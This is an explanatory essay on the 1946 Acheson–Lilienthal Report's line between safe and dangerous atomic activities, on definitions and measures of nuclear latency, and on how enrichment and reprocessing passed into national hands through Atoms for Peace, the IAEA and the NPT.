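# Nuclear latency and the 1946 line between safe and dangerous atomic activities

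## What did the 1946 report call safe and dangerous, and why?

Nuclear latency is the ability of a state that has not built nuclear weapons to do so. It is a matter of degree. A country that can enrich uranium is much closer to a weapon than one whose only nuclear installation is a university reactor, although both may truthfully describe their work as peaceful. Civilian and military programmes are hard to tell apart because they start from the same raw material and use the same kinds of plant for much of the process.

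Within months of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, American officials were looking for a way to manage that overlap. In March 1946 a board of five consultants to the State Department proposed dividing atomic work into two classes. An international authority would own and run all the dangerous work, while nations, universities and firms could do the rest under licence. The board's paper is known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state whose committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, who chaired the board. The plan failed at the United Nations, and nations later took up many of the activities it had classed as dangerous. The boundary between the two classes, the 1946 line, is an early and unusually explicit attempt to decide which parts of a dangerous technology can stay open to everyone. Legislators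 face a similar task today when they exempt low-risk artificial intelligence from regulation.

### Fissile material and how states obtain it

Reactors and nuclear weapons both get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei by neutrons. Each split releases more neutrons, and if enough of these split other nuclei, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. Few substances can sustain a chain reaction. The two most important for weapons and power are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009). The numbers identify isotopes, versions of an element that differ only in their number of neutrons. Plutonium and uranium rich in uranium-235 are usually called fissile material.

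The uranium route begins with ore. Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, and only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which is difficult and expensive because the two isotopes have almost the same chemical and physical properties. A typical power reactor uses uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 per cent, while weapons programmes usually go to 90 per cent or more. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, sets the threshold for highly enriched uranium at 20 per cent. A government's engineers can reconfigure a commercial enrichment plant to produce weapon material.

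The plutonium route requires a reactor. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, but uranium-238 turns into it after absorbing a neutron, so a reactor whose fuel contains uranium-238 makes plutonium as it runs. The plutonium stays in the used fuel, mixed with highly radioactive waste, until someone separates it chemically, a step called reprocessing. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021), the United States developed reprocessing for the wartime weapons programme, and scientists later found civilian uses for it.

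Obtaining these materials is most of the work of building a bomb. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes their scarcity as the "main constraining factor". According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the American wartime programme had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. About 84 per cent of that went to Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, and Hanford, the site in Washington State that made plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took about 4 per cent. The gap is partly due to haste, because the engineers at Oak Ridge built three enrichment plants, each using a different method. Even so, the most expensive of the three cost about seven times as much as Los Alamos.

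The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a weapon. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, cautions against reading the figure as the minimum needed for a bomb. It is a planning number, and lowering it would require the agency to inspect more often and its member states to pay for the inspections.

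### Why the consultants wanted a line at all

The board worked for just over seven weeks. Its members were Lilienthal, executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos. They visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and questioned scientists, industrial experts and geologists. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the report was mainly Oppenheimer's work.

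*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) rejected the obvious scheme, a treaty outlawing the bomb with inspectors to enforce it. It described peaceful and military development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent", so a nation with a working plutonium reactor could use the plutonium for weapons whenever it chose. Its neighbours would have little assurance beyond its word, and their suspicion would give them a reason to start secret programmes of their own. Inspection on the necessary scale also looked unworkable. One estimate put the staff needed to guard a single nationally run enrichment plant at 300, and those inspectors would have had to check people as well as instruments. An agency that only policed would also fall behind the science, and its inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory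 if they did not know its working principle.

The 1946 report proposed instead to make certain operations unlawful for anyone except the international authority, whatever their purpose. If nations could mine uranium for peaceful use, an inspector would have to establish what each mine was for. With mining reserved to the authority, a mine opened by anyone else would itself be a "red light".

This reasoning leads ultimately to an international monopoly of the whole field, which the consultants also rejected. In their chapter on safe and dangerous activities, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they argued that a total monopoly would disrupt existing industry, lose public support and bring back some of the suspicion and deceit they expected from an inspection system. They also argued that a large open field would keep the authority's experts in touch with outside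 science and help prevent "bureaucratic inbreeding". Leaving safe activities open therefore made the restrictions on dangerous ones politically bearable.

### The tests for danger and safety

Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it offered a solution to one of three problems in making atomic weapons: providing raw materials, producing fissile material in suitable quality and quantity, and using that material to make a weapon. By this definition, uranium mining is dangerous even though a country with a mine still needs enrichment plants or reactors, and then weapon factories, before it has a bomb. An activity is also dangerous if "subtle alterations" would make it offer such a solution. An example is a reactor that generates electricity but could make bomb material after minor changes in operation.

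Safe activities had to meet the demanding standard of being "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons" with minimal supervision, whatever their operators intended. An inspector could not judge a future government by the good intentions of the one in power in 1946, but an installation unable to produce weapon material would be safe under either.

The consultants added a rule about quantity, because very little work with uranium or plutonium would count as safe if a single gram made it dangerous. Under this rule, amounts of material that are small compared with what a weapon needs, and plants with similarly small output, need not count as dangerous. The consultants also relied on denaturing, which means adding another isotope of the same element to fissile material so that it no longer readily serves as an explosive but still works as reactor fuel. Within weeks,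 twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, qualified the idea. They warned in a statement of 9 April 1946 that denaturing "cannot of itself eliminate the dangers of atomic warfare" (printed in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946).

The report graded installations by how much material they held and whether it was denatured. An installation was safe if its material was both denatured and too little for a bomb, provided that it did not itself make large quantities of suitable material. An installation that met only one of the two conditions might still be safe "with some safeguards in the form of supervision". Anything that used or made large amounts of material that was not denatured, or not necessarily denatured, was dangerous. The consultants had already departed from their own standard in the middle grade, since safety there depended partly on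 supervision.

### The activities left open to nations

Barnard and colleagues then gave a numbered list of seven activities, starting with three that they regarded as safe. The clearest case was the use of radioactive tracers, small amounts of radioactive material that doctors and scientists follow through a body or a chemical process. Barnard and colleagues saw no reason to limit tracer use on grounds of safety.

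The second activity the report called safe was operating small research reactors on denatured fuel. Designers could keep a reactor's power too low to produce militarily significant amounts of fissile material but still obtain neutron and gamma-ray sources of "unparalleled intensity". The reactors were expected to be used for research in physics, chemistry and biology, for treating materials with radiation, and for making radioactive substances that decay too quickly to be shipped from a distant plant. The consultants thought that even the combined fuel of many such reactors would not provide a practical way to make a weapon. In a later chapter, which Atomic Archive also reproduces, they found "no real danger" in the material that a dozen or more of these reactors could produce in one country. The authority would approve each design, lease the fuel, and occasionally send its own research staff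 to visit as both colleagues and inspectors.

The third entry, large power reactors burning denatured fuel, was "more marginal from the standpoint of safety". These reactors would produce 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts and contain no additional uranium or thorium, so they would consume fissile material without making more. (Today's power reactors don't fit this description, because their fuel is mostly uranium-238 and they make plutonium.) To turn the contents of such a reactor into weapons, a government would have to shut it down, remove the radioactive waste and the denaturant from the fuel, and set up weapon factories. The consultants thought this might take "some two or three years" and would yield a small number of weapons.

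The consultants classed this power reactor as safe because, although a government could in principle make bombs from its fuel, doing so would be slow and conspicuous enough for other countries to notice and react. In return, they asked for supervision of the reactor's design, construction and operation. Its safety also depended on keeping enrichment out of national hands. In the Department of State's April release, the twelve scientists warned that without reasonable assurance that a country had no separation plants, it would be unwise to count on a delay of even a year.

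Safe reactors also depended on dangerous plants, which were the only source of their fissile material. Barnard and colleagues stated that safe operations were possible only because dangerous ones went on at the same time, under international management. They calculated that for every kilowatt generated in a safe reactor, about one kilowatt must be generated in the dangerous installations that had made its fuel. If atomic power grew large, about half of it would therefore belong to the international authority and about half would be open to competition. Safe power reactors would have to wait until a stockpile of fuel existed, which they thought fortunate because the delay would leave time to study how to supervise them.

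### The activities reserved to the authority

The report listed prospecting, mining and refining of uranium first among the dangerous activities, and included thorium "to a lesser extent". Uranium is the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction, so controlling it would in principle control every later step. Thorium cannot maintain one unaided, but a country with a fair amount of uranium could use it to produce more explosive material. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes, traces the confidence in mining controls to a belief that uranium was extremely scarce. The consultants, Barnard and colleagues, made a narrower argument. They described both elements as relatively abundant around the world and expected prospectors to find many new deposits, but they considered rich concentrations rare, which limited the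 area that the authority's geologists would have to watch. Much of their plan depended on this, because control of raw materials was to be the authority's first task and the condition for all the others.

The next dangerous activity on the list was enrichment "by any methods now known to us", wording that left room for methods not yet invented. The plants at Oak Ridge were enormous and used enormous amounts of power. The consultants thought this would probably always be so, but added that it was "not a law of nature".

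The sixth entry covered reactors for making plutonium and the plants that extract it, the work later known as reprocessing. These reactors would also generate heat and electricity, so the authority would become a large power producer inside national economies. It would have to place its plants for strategic reasons, spreading them among countries so that no government could gain an advantage by seizing those on its own soil. A seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and the consultants estimated in the chapter on the authority's organisation (Atomic Archive's text) that a year or more would then pass before the offender had enough weapons to influence a war. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, was more worried. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said he thought a government might produce a bomb within 12 months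 of a seizure, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Research and development in atomic explosives came last. The consultants wanted to reserve this research for the authority rather than end it. They thought that it was dangerous not to know what weapons might become possible, and that only the best-informed body in the world could tell where the line between safe and dangerous activities should be.

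### A line that would have to move

The chapter on safe and dangerous activities ends by warning that the line between them "will not stay fixed". Barnard and colleagues wrote that only constant re-examination could give confidence that the line was in the right place, and that an international agency not qualified to re-examine it would not deserve confidence. They expected the line to shift in either direction. Weapon designers might learn to use denatured material, for example, and engineers would surely find cheaper and simpler ways to produce fissile material. The consultants claimed that their scheme was valid for "the next decade or two" and asked for enough flexibility to deal with what came after.

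The need to re-examine the line between safe and dangerous activities explains why the 1946 report proposed an authority that would mine, build reactors and do research. Its staff would learn of a new process by working on it, or by working beside the national laboratories that leased fuel from the authority. Inspectors with no other duties would hear about it late, if at all.

The procedure for moving the line was much less developed. A charter could list the clearly safe and clearly dangerous activities, but the consultants expected great difficulty with those in between. They also left open which changes the authority could make alone, which could go to a body such as the Security Council, and which would need the consent of individual nations. In the chapter that Atomic Archive reproduces, they listed among the problems of licensing how the authority could withdraw a safe activity from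 nations if new discoveries showed it to be dangerous. Their only answer was that they believed such difficulties were "of manageable proportions". This was a serious gap because, unlike releasing an activity from control, reclassifying one as dangerous would require governments and firms to surrender plants they had already paid for.

Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the line between safe and dangerous activities and the provision for revising it, and he added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violations. The commission approved its report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper dispatch in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, objected to losing the veto and wanted a ban on atomic weapons to come first,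 according to a cable sent home that day by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). The Department of Energy's *International Control* says the plan had effectively failed by early 1947, while the Soviet Union continued developing its own bomb and the United States enlarged its arsenal.

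## What is nuclear latency and how is it measured?

No international authority took charge of enrichment and reprocessing, so national governments built the plants. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries built at least one, and ten of them acquired nuclear weapons. The other 21 had some means of producing fissile material but no bomb. Analysts usually call this position latency, but they disagree on how much ability a state needs to qualify. Published estimates of the number of latent states range from five to 69, depending on the definition.

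### Ability, intention and activity

Scott Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, defined latency as how quickly a government could develop a weapon from its present level of technology if it chose to. He distinguished this from self-sufficiency, which is how much of a long weapons programme a country could carry out without foreign help. A state that had bought a reprocessing plant abroad might be close to a weapon but unable to build a second plant. No country has ever been fully self-sufficient, and even the United States and the Soviet Union drew on foreign scientists or spies.

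A government hedges when it intentionally keeps open the option of building a nuclear weapon without deciding to build one. In *Never Say Never Again*, Ariel Levite listed hedging alongside restraint and the reversal of weapons programmes to explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states predicted in the 1960s never appeared. He gave the United States most of the credit for creating a political climate that discouraged proliferation.

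Outsiders have to infer hedging, often from plants that also have an ordinary commercial purpose. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, notes that Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity and that the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. Governments are therefore considering building their own enrichment plants to guard against a fuel shortage. Levite (2019) urged researchers to consider alternative explanations even for activity that looks like work on weapons.

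A weapons programme is an effort to make a bomb, with its own staff and budget. A country can have one even if its latency is low. Libya had one, but an American commission described the country in 2005 as "an inept bungler". The Netherlands has latency because it has commercial enrichment plants, but it has shown no serious interest in weapons. A threshold state has enough latency to build a weapon quickly, although there is no agreed number of weeks or months that counts as "quickly".

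Some analysts want to include intent in the definition of latency. The Strategist's *Nuclear latency and the future strategic environment* argues that negotiators and inspectors need a definition covering both capability and intent. *Nuclear Weapons Latency* proposes a method for estimating the time to a deliverable weapon and adjusts the estimate for a state's motives. Including intent is reasonable for a forecast, because a determined government will move faster than a reluctant one. It is less useful for studying whether capability changes intent, which requires measuring the two separately. Intent can also be unsettled, as in the governments Sagan describes as ambivalent, whose leaders are undecided or divided about what their nuclear plants are for.

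### Getting close without breaking a rule

In 1976 the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that a country could come within days or hours of a bomb without violating its promise not to make one. Safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether material stays in peaceful use, exist to give other governments warning. The warning is useful only if they have time to act after a government diverts its material and before it has a weapon. Wohlstetter worried that civilian nuclear programmes were shortening this critical time.

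Before a government can use the plutonium in used reactor fuel for a bomb, it must reprocess the fuel, which is slow and conspicuous. Once a civilian plant has separated the plutonium, that delay is gone. The agreements of the 1970s generally allowed separation and let countries keep the plutonium as future fuel. Inspectors could confirm every year that nothing was missing while the stock grew large enough for many weapons. Wohlstetter judged that the export rules let a country without weapons get closer to exploding a plutonium bomb than the United States had been in the spring of 1947, when its bombs were in pieces and it had no skilled teams to assemble them.

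A government could reach this position by building a civilian programme in good faith. It could then decide whether to build weapons later, when little work remained. This is latency without hedging, and a test of the government's present intentions would not detect it.

The 1946 consultants had also relied on warning time when they classed denatured power reactors as safe. Wohlstetter applied the same reasoning to activities that nations by then carried out themselves, and he wanted exporters to deny them any material that could quickly be turned into explosives. He argued that it would now take less to push these countries into building bombs, not that most of them would do so. Earlier forecasts had failed, he noted, because they assumed that any country able to build a weapon would build one.

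### Indices of industry

In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that by some estimates 40 countries or more knew how to make nuclear weapons, but that they would also need the fissile material. Sagan traced how the remark changed as others repeated it. The Austrian government turned "know-how" into "technical capability", and Greenpeace cited ElBaradei for the claim that 35 to 40 countries could build weapons within several months.

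Sagan found a similar mistake in academic measures. In a 1984 book, the political scientist Stephen Meyer judged countries by ten indicators, including uranium deposits, electricity supply and the production of steel and nitric acid. Some skills were hard to count directly, so he treated three years of running a research reactor as evidence of nuclear engineering expertise. He presumed that a country had specialists in electronics and explosives if it made cars, or if it assembled them and also made radios and televisions. Meyer concluded that 34 states had a latent capability in 1982. Richard Stoll's update put the figure at 48 for 1992, but Stoll assumed that every country could buy uranium, so the two totals are not comparable.

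Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke revised the index again in 2007, dropping three of the indicators and counting uranium that a country had obtained for its reactors. On their scale, Trinidad and Tobago, which had no uranium and no experience with research reactors, ranked above North Korea in 2001, though North Korea had already separated plutonium and would test a weapon five years later. South Africa also fell short of full capability because it lacked chemical engineers and nitric acid production. It had built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and still held at least 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium after dismantling them.

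Such indices give some indication of whether a country could sustain a long programme from its own resources, but little of how quickly it could build a weapon, because they don't record whether it has fissile material or a plant to make it. The error matters for policy. Sagan objected that scholars had used inflated counts to argue that controls on nuclear technology had failed and that tightening them would be futile.

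### Counts of plants

A more direct measure is whether a country has an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (2016), which the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann developed with Benjamin Tkach, lists 253 plants from 1939 to 2012. The article that introduced the dataset reported 241. The dataset records each plant's dates and method, whether it served military purposes, whether construction began in secret and whether another state helped.

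According to Fuhrmann and Tkach, the number of plants in operation peaked in 1987 at 99, in 22 countries. It fell sharply after the Soviet collapse, when Russia and the United States dismantled much of their weapons industries. About 40 per cent of all the plants served only civilian purposes. Twenty-seven of the 31 countries had foreign help with at least one plant, which supports Sagan's doubts about self-sufficiency as a test.

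The number of latent states depends on how much capability a state needs to qualify. Fuhrmann and Tkach count any state with one working plant, and about 40 per cent of the plants were laboratory installations, the smallest class. Their count includes Yugoslavia, which could separate only small amounts of plutonium. A stricter study counted only countries without weapons that produced fuel on a large scale, and found five. It left out South Africa, where smaller plants could make enough material for bombs. Such counts also miss secret plants, and having a plant does not show how soon a country could have a weapon.

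### Estimates of time

Wohlstetter and his colleagues estimated this delay in *Swords from Plowshares*, a 1977 book that Sagan reviews. They thought nine countries with access to fissile material, including Japan, West Germany and Canada, could make a bomb within one year. They estimated that fifteen others, which had a reactor but no fissile material outside its fuel, would need four years, the time it takes to build a reprocessing plant. Countries starting from nothing would need at least six.

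These engineering estimates were based on American experience and assumed a competent, united government that met no serious obstruction from abroad. In 2006 Robert Harney and colleagues divided a uranium weapon project into 196 tasks and estimated that a crash programme would take just under five years to produce six weapons. Even a state that already had a prototype enrichment plant would need about four years to produce its first weapon. Sagan suspected that the Harney figures were too long for some countries, because they included testing and safety work that an impatient government could skip. Estimates also vary with the goal, since a crude device takes less time than a warhead small enough for a missile.

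Political factors are harder to include in an estimate of how long a country would need to build a weapon. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, started a weapons programme in the 1960s but gave it little money, partly because its head was an ally of his main rival. But bad government does not reliably stop a programme. Corruption and fear pervaded Saddam Hussein's Iraq, yet inspectors found after the 1991 Gulf War that its secret programme was much closer to a weapon than the CIA had thought.

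Breakout time, a narrower measure best known from the dispute over Iran, is an estimate of how long a country would need, after deciding to build a weapon, to have enough fissile material for one. Analysts calculate it from the capacity of the country's plants and the stock of material they can start with. It excludes the time needed to design and build the weapon and fit it to a missile or aircraft, so a breakout time of one month does not mean the country could have a usable bomb in a month.

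### How reactor fuel shortens the path

Separative work measures the effort of enriching uranium, most of which comes early in the process. Only about seven of every thousand atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. Raising their share to 4 per cent, as in reactor fuel, means removing more than 800 of the other atoms.

Suppose a plant would need 12 months to turn natural uranium into one significant quantity at 90 per cent, and it has plenty of starting material at each level. The table shows roughly how much of the work is complete at each level and how long the plant would take to finish.

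| Share of uranium-235 | Atoms left from the original thousand | Separative work already done | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 per cent (natural) | 1,000 | none | 12 months |
| 4 per cent | 175 | about two-thirds | 4 months |
| 20 per cent | 35 | about nine-tenths | 5 weeks |
| 60 per cent | 12 | about 98 per cent | just over a week |
| 90 per cent | 8 | all | none |

The atom counts assume that no uranium-235 is lost. In practice, some is lost in the waste, and the shares of work vary by a few percentage points depending on how much. The times do not include any delay in adapting the plant.

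This plant's product does not show how quickly it could make material for a weapon. The product is reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent, which is useless as an explosive. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives 20 per cent as the lowest concentration generally considered practicable for weapons. But the fuel in the plant's store has already had two-thirds of the work needed to turn it into weapons material, and the same machinery can do the rest. A plant that made the same fuel with 12 times the capacity could finish in about ten days.

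The 1946 report would have classed both plants as dangerous. A rule that looks only at the level of enrichment would pass both.

This calculation applies to overt breakout, in which a government uses plants that inspectors know about and accepts that others will probably notice. It might first give the 90 days' notice required to leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Work at a secret plant may take much longer, but foreign governments would not know it had begun, and they would get no warning from an estimate based on declared plants. Of the 31 countries in Fuhrmann and Tkach's data, 21 began at least one plant covertly. Such secrecy is one reason for inspectors to track ordinary reactor fuel, because a hidden plant supplied with it would have only a third of the work left to do.

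### What states gain from staying close

In March 1977 General Ivan Kukoč, a senior Yugoslav commander, warned that his country would make nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He said that whether it did so depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter in Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024), uses this episode to introduce the idea that an unarmed state can deter others through its ability to build a bomb.

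Fuhrmann proposes three ways latent deterrence might work. An attack could push the victim into acquiring nuclear weapons, which the attacker would then have to face. The victim could also build a bomb during a long conflict and strike back later. Finally, a potential attacker might doubt that its target has no nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann takes a position between scholars who dismiss latent deterrence and those who consider it a good substitute for an arsenal.

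Some statistical evidence supports this. Fuhrmann and Tkach examined disputes from 1945 to 2000 and found that a state with an enrichment or reprocessing plant was nearly 40 per cent less likely to be the target of a military threat or attack in a given year. They called the result preliminary and stressed that it was a correlation. Nuclear facilities have also provoked attacks, as when Israel bombed sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 because it feared what their governments might do with them.

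Whereas deterrence aims to preserve the existing situation, Tristan Volpe's *Atomic Leverage* (2017) examines how states use latency to extract concessions, particularly from Washington. Volpe argues that the best bargaining position is a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much. A state with too little cannot convincingly threaten to build a bomb, while one with too much has trouble convincing anyone that it will hold back once it gets what it asked for. In his later book *Leveraging Latency*, as summarised by New Books Network, Volpe ties the limits of that range to the capacity to produce fissile material.

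In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) named three conditions for latent nuclear deterrence to work: the means to make fissile material, an ability to convince others that the country is not bent on arming, and stakes high enough to make the threat believable. He considered Germany, the Netherlands and Japan especially well placed because few if any foreign observers believe they are working on a bomb. A government already under suspicion could get much less benefit from the same plants.

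## How did activities listed as dangerous pass into national hands?

The 1946 list of dangerous activities included the enrichment and reprocessing plants that make a country latent, as well as reactors for making plutonium. By 1970 governments could lawfully own all of them. Governments had adopted a different test, although nobody had found these installations to be safer than the consultants had thought. The consultants had judged an installation by what it was physically able to do, whoever ran it. Under the later rules, the owner declared what the installation was for, and inspectors checked that it was still used for that purpose.

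### Secrecy instead of an authority

While the United Nations was still discussing Baruch's plan, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, often called the McMahon Act. It barred any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* reproduces this clause and the Act's definition of restricted data, which covered weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for power. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the wartime programme, could release such data only if publication would not harm national defence.

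The United States also tried to control the raw material. It joined with Britain and Canada to buy almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc, according to Fischer's history of the IAEA. The consultants had wanted an international authority to control uranium on everyone's behalf, but these three governments were doing it on their own.

Secrecy did not hold back the larger countries for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, although American officials had assumed it might need up to 20 years, and Britain followed in 1952. Smaller countries were building reactors too. Norway and the Netherlands, neither of which had taken part in the wartime project, were running a joint reactor in 1951. American companies were beginning to worry about losing foreign markets to the British and Canadians.

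In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that nations run their own programmes and report to inspectors. The United States and its allies rejected this as inadequate. Barnard and colleagues had likewise objected to relying on inspection alone. Fischer notes that the Soviet scheme was similar to the one governments accepted 20 years later in the NPT, except that it would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union.

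### Eisenhower's offer

In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the knowledge several nations already had would eventually reach others, "possibly all others". He proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would store the material and allocate it for medicine, agriculture and electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world".

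Eisenhower was trying to reduce a different danger from the one the consultants had addressed. A State Department panel, chaired by Oppenheimer, feared that the Soviet Union might soon have enough weapons and bombers to destroy 100 key industrial targets in American cities. According to Fischer in *Looking back*, the new agency's main purpose was to reduce both stockpiles until neither side had enough for a surprise knockout blow. Moving uranium from an American weapons store to a foreign reactor was a small step towards reducing that danger. But the consultants had worried about which nations held such material at all, and the same transfer could make that problem worse.

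Eisenhower also reversed the order of the 1946 plan, in which control of uranium came first and national reactors later. He thought a "great virtue" of his proposal was that work could begin without the suspicions that negotiating a complete system of worldwide inspection would arouse.

The programme also had less idealistic motives. Krige, in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, calls it a propaganda exercise, meant partly to distract attention from the rapid growth of the American arsenal. Eisenhower's aides suggested contributing an amount of material that the United States could easily spare but the Soviet Union would find hard to match. The AEC was also trying to persuade reluctant American firms to invest in nuclear power. The economic case was weak, so officials appealed to national prestige and the race with the Soviet Union.

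In April 1954 Soviet diplomats objected that generating electricity from atomic energy on an industrial scale would also produce more weapon material, according to the State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956). The Americans replied that ways could be devised to guard against diversion from power reactors, but they did not yet have a system for doing so. Fischer quotes Gerard Smith, an American official, who recalled having to explain to the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the Soviet foreign minister was better informed on this point than Dulles was. When the Soviets asked how the United States would stop the spread of weapon material, Smith said, "The best we could reply was that 'ways could be found'."

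### The 1954 Act and the Geneva conference

Eisenhower signed a new Atomic Energy Act on 30 August 1954. It let the United States supply reactors, fuel and information to countries that signed an agreement for cooperation. It also relaxed the test for releasing secret data, which the AEC could now publish if there was no "undue risk" to national defence. Turkey signed the first agreement under the Act in May 1955, and by the end of 1959 the United States had agreements with 42 countries. The Soviet Union, which was competing for influence in the same countries, had 26 agreements by 1968.

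Senator John Pastore told Congress that if the Soviet Union were the first to bring atomic energy to Asia, "we shall have lost the battle". A secret progress report by the State Department and AEC (1957) listed the programme's official objectives, including American leadership, unity among non-communist countries, frustrating Soviet efforts and continued access to foreign uranium. The last objective listed was preventing the diversion of material to weapons.

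The new law also cleared the way for a conference in Geneva in August 1955, where about 1,500 delegates presented more than 1,000 papers. According to a press dispatch, *Industrial Use of Atom*, the American delegation handed over eight volumes of technical information on the second day, including details of six types of reactor. Governments competed to declassify information. France published the technology of reprocessing, until then a closely guarded secret, and Fischer suspects that it did so partly to put pressure on the United States. He adds that the only nuclear technologies still secret afterwards were enrichment and bomb construction.

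The United States kept releasing information after the delegates went home. By February 1956, Krige reports, officials had reviewed 25,000 technical reports, declassifying about a third completely and opening about a quarter to engineers with a limited clearance. By January 1960, nearly all American information on isolating and handling plutonium was open. Quist says that industry could now use this information and that it would serve equally well for separating plutonium for weapons.

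No new discovery explains how reprocessing passed into national hands. *Time for Nuclear Recycling?* (Pochon 2026) notes that the few countries that reprocess civilian fuel still use the method first developed to produce weapon material. The United States supported commercial reprocessing at home and abroad until 1976, when it changed its policy because it doubted the economics and feared that weapons would spread.

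A draft declassification guide shows that purpose was replacing capability as the test of what to restrict. According to AEC minutes, the guide would release information on power reactors but withhold the technology of "production reactors", which make plutonium for weapons. Power reactors make plutonium too, as the Soviet diplomats had pointed out. The guide also proposed releasing two older enrichment methods, so secrecy about enrichment was loosening.

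Within two months of the conference, the AEC analyst Harold Knapp had drafted a warning about Atoms for Peace. *Control of Peacetime Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955), a State Department memorandum, summarises his argument that the spread of reactors and plutonium separation was a greater threat than the material supplied by the United States. Knapp estimated that any reasonably industrialised country could now learn from open publications how to build a separation plant for about half a million dollars. The plant could handle around 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, more than two significant quantities by the IAEA's later figure. A reactor able to produce that much would cost $10 million to $15 million, and the two together would cost less than 1 per cent of what the United States had spent on its wartime programme by the end of 1945, even without allowing for inflation. Knapp's figures did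 not include designing or building a bomb, but he thought the threat of a weapons capability in countries such as the Netherlands, Israel and Argentina was "not remote".

The memorandum also records Baruch's complaint to Dulles that control of peaceful atomic energy seemed to have dropped out of active consideration. The official who wrote the memorandum answered that his colleagues had it very much in mind while drafting the new agency's statute, and still thought it possible, in the right circumstances, to control the operation of power reactors.

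### The bargain behind the IAEA

The IAEA came into being on 29 July 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to ensure that its help did not further any military purpose. The AEC's official historians, whom Fischer quotes, wrote that promotion and control were "contradictory", because success in one tended to hurt the other. American officials had faced this problem while preparing for the negotiations, when they doubted that effective safeguards were technically possible. One task force concluded that a single medium-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors.

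John Hall, who ran the AEC's international division, did not think this meant the United States should abandon Atoms for Peace. He argued that withdrawal would embarrass Eisenhower without stopping the spread of weapons, because countries that cared less about diversion would supply the reactors instead. He thought the United States should remain a supplier and use that position to impose conditions.

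The agency's powers looked strong. Its inspectors were to have access "at all times to all places and data" connected with the items under safeguards. But it could examine a plant's design only to check that the plant would serve no military purpose, met safety standards and allowed for inspection, and it could review a country's method of reprocessing only on similarly narrow grounds. The statute thus allowed nations to reprocess under supervision, whereas under the 1946 plan a nation would have committed a violation just by owning a reprocessing plant.

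One provision of the draft statute came closer to the 1946 plan. It let the agency require countries to deposit any plutonium they did not need for reactors in operation or under construction. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, objected that this would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the countries that received help, and the French and Swiss delegations devised a compromise. India also resisted safeguards on natural uranium, which it planned to use in a reactor supplied by Canada. Several developing countries compared the whole system to colonial rule. Their complaint had some merit, because countries that built their own plants without the agency's help did not have to accept inspection.

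Eisenhower's bank of fissile material never became important. Many members of Congress preferred to supply allies directly so that they could decide who received American material. The International Atomic Energy Agency was left to inspect and promote programmes that nations owned. Unlike the authority proposed in 1946, it had no dangerous plants of its own to run and learn from.

### Article IV

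The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to make or acquire them, and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, Article IV affirmed every party's "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, consistent with that promise. It also gave parties the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.

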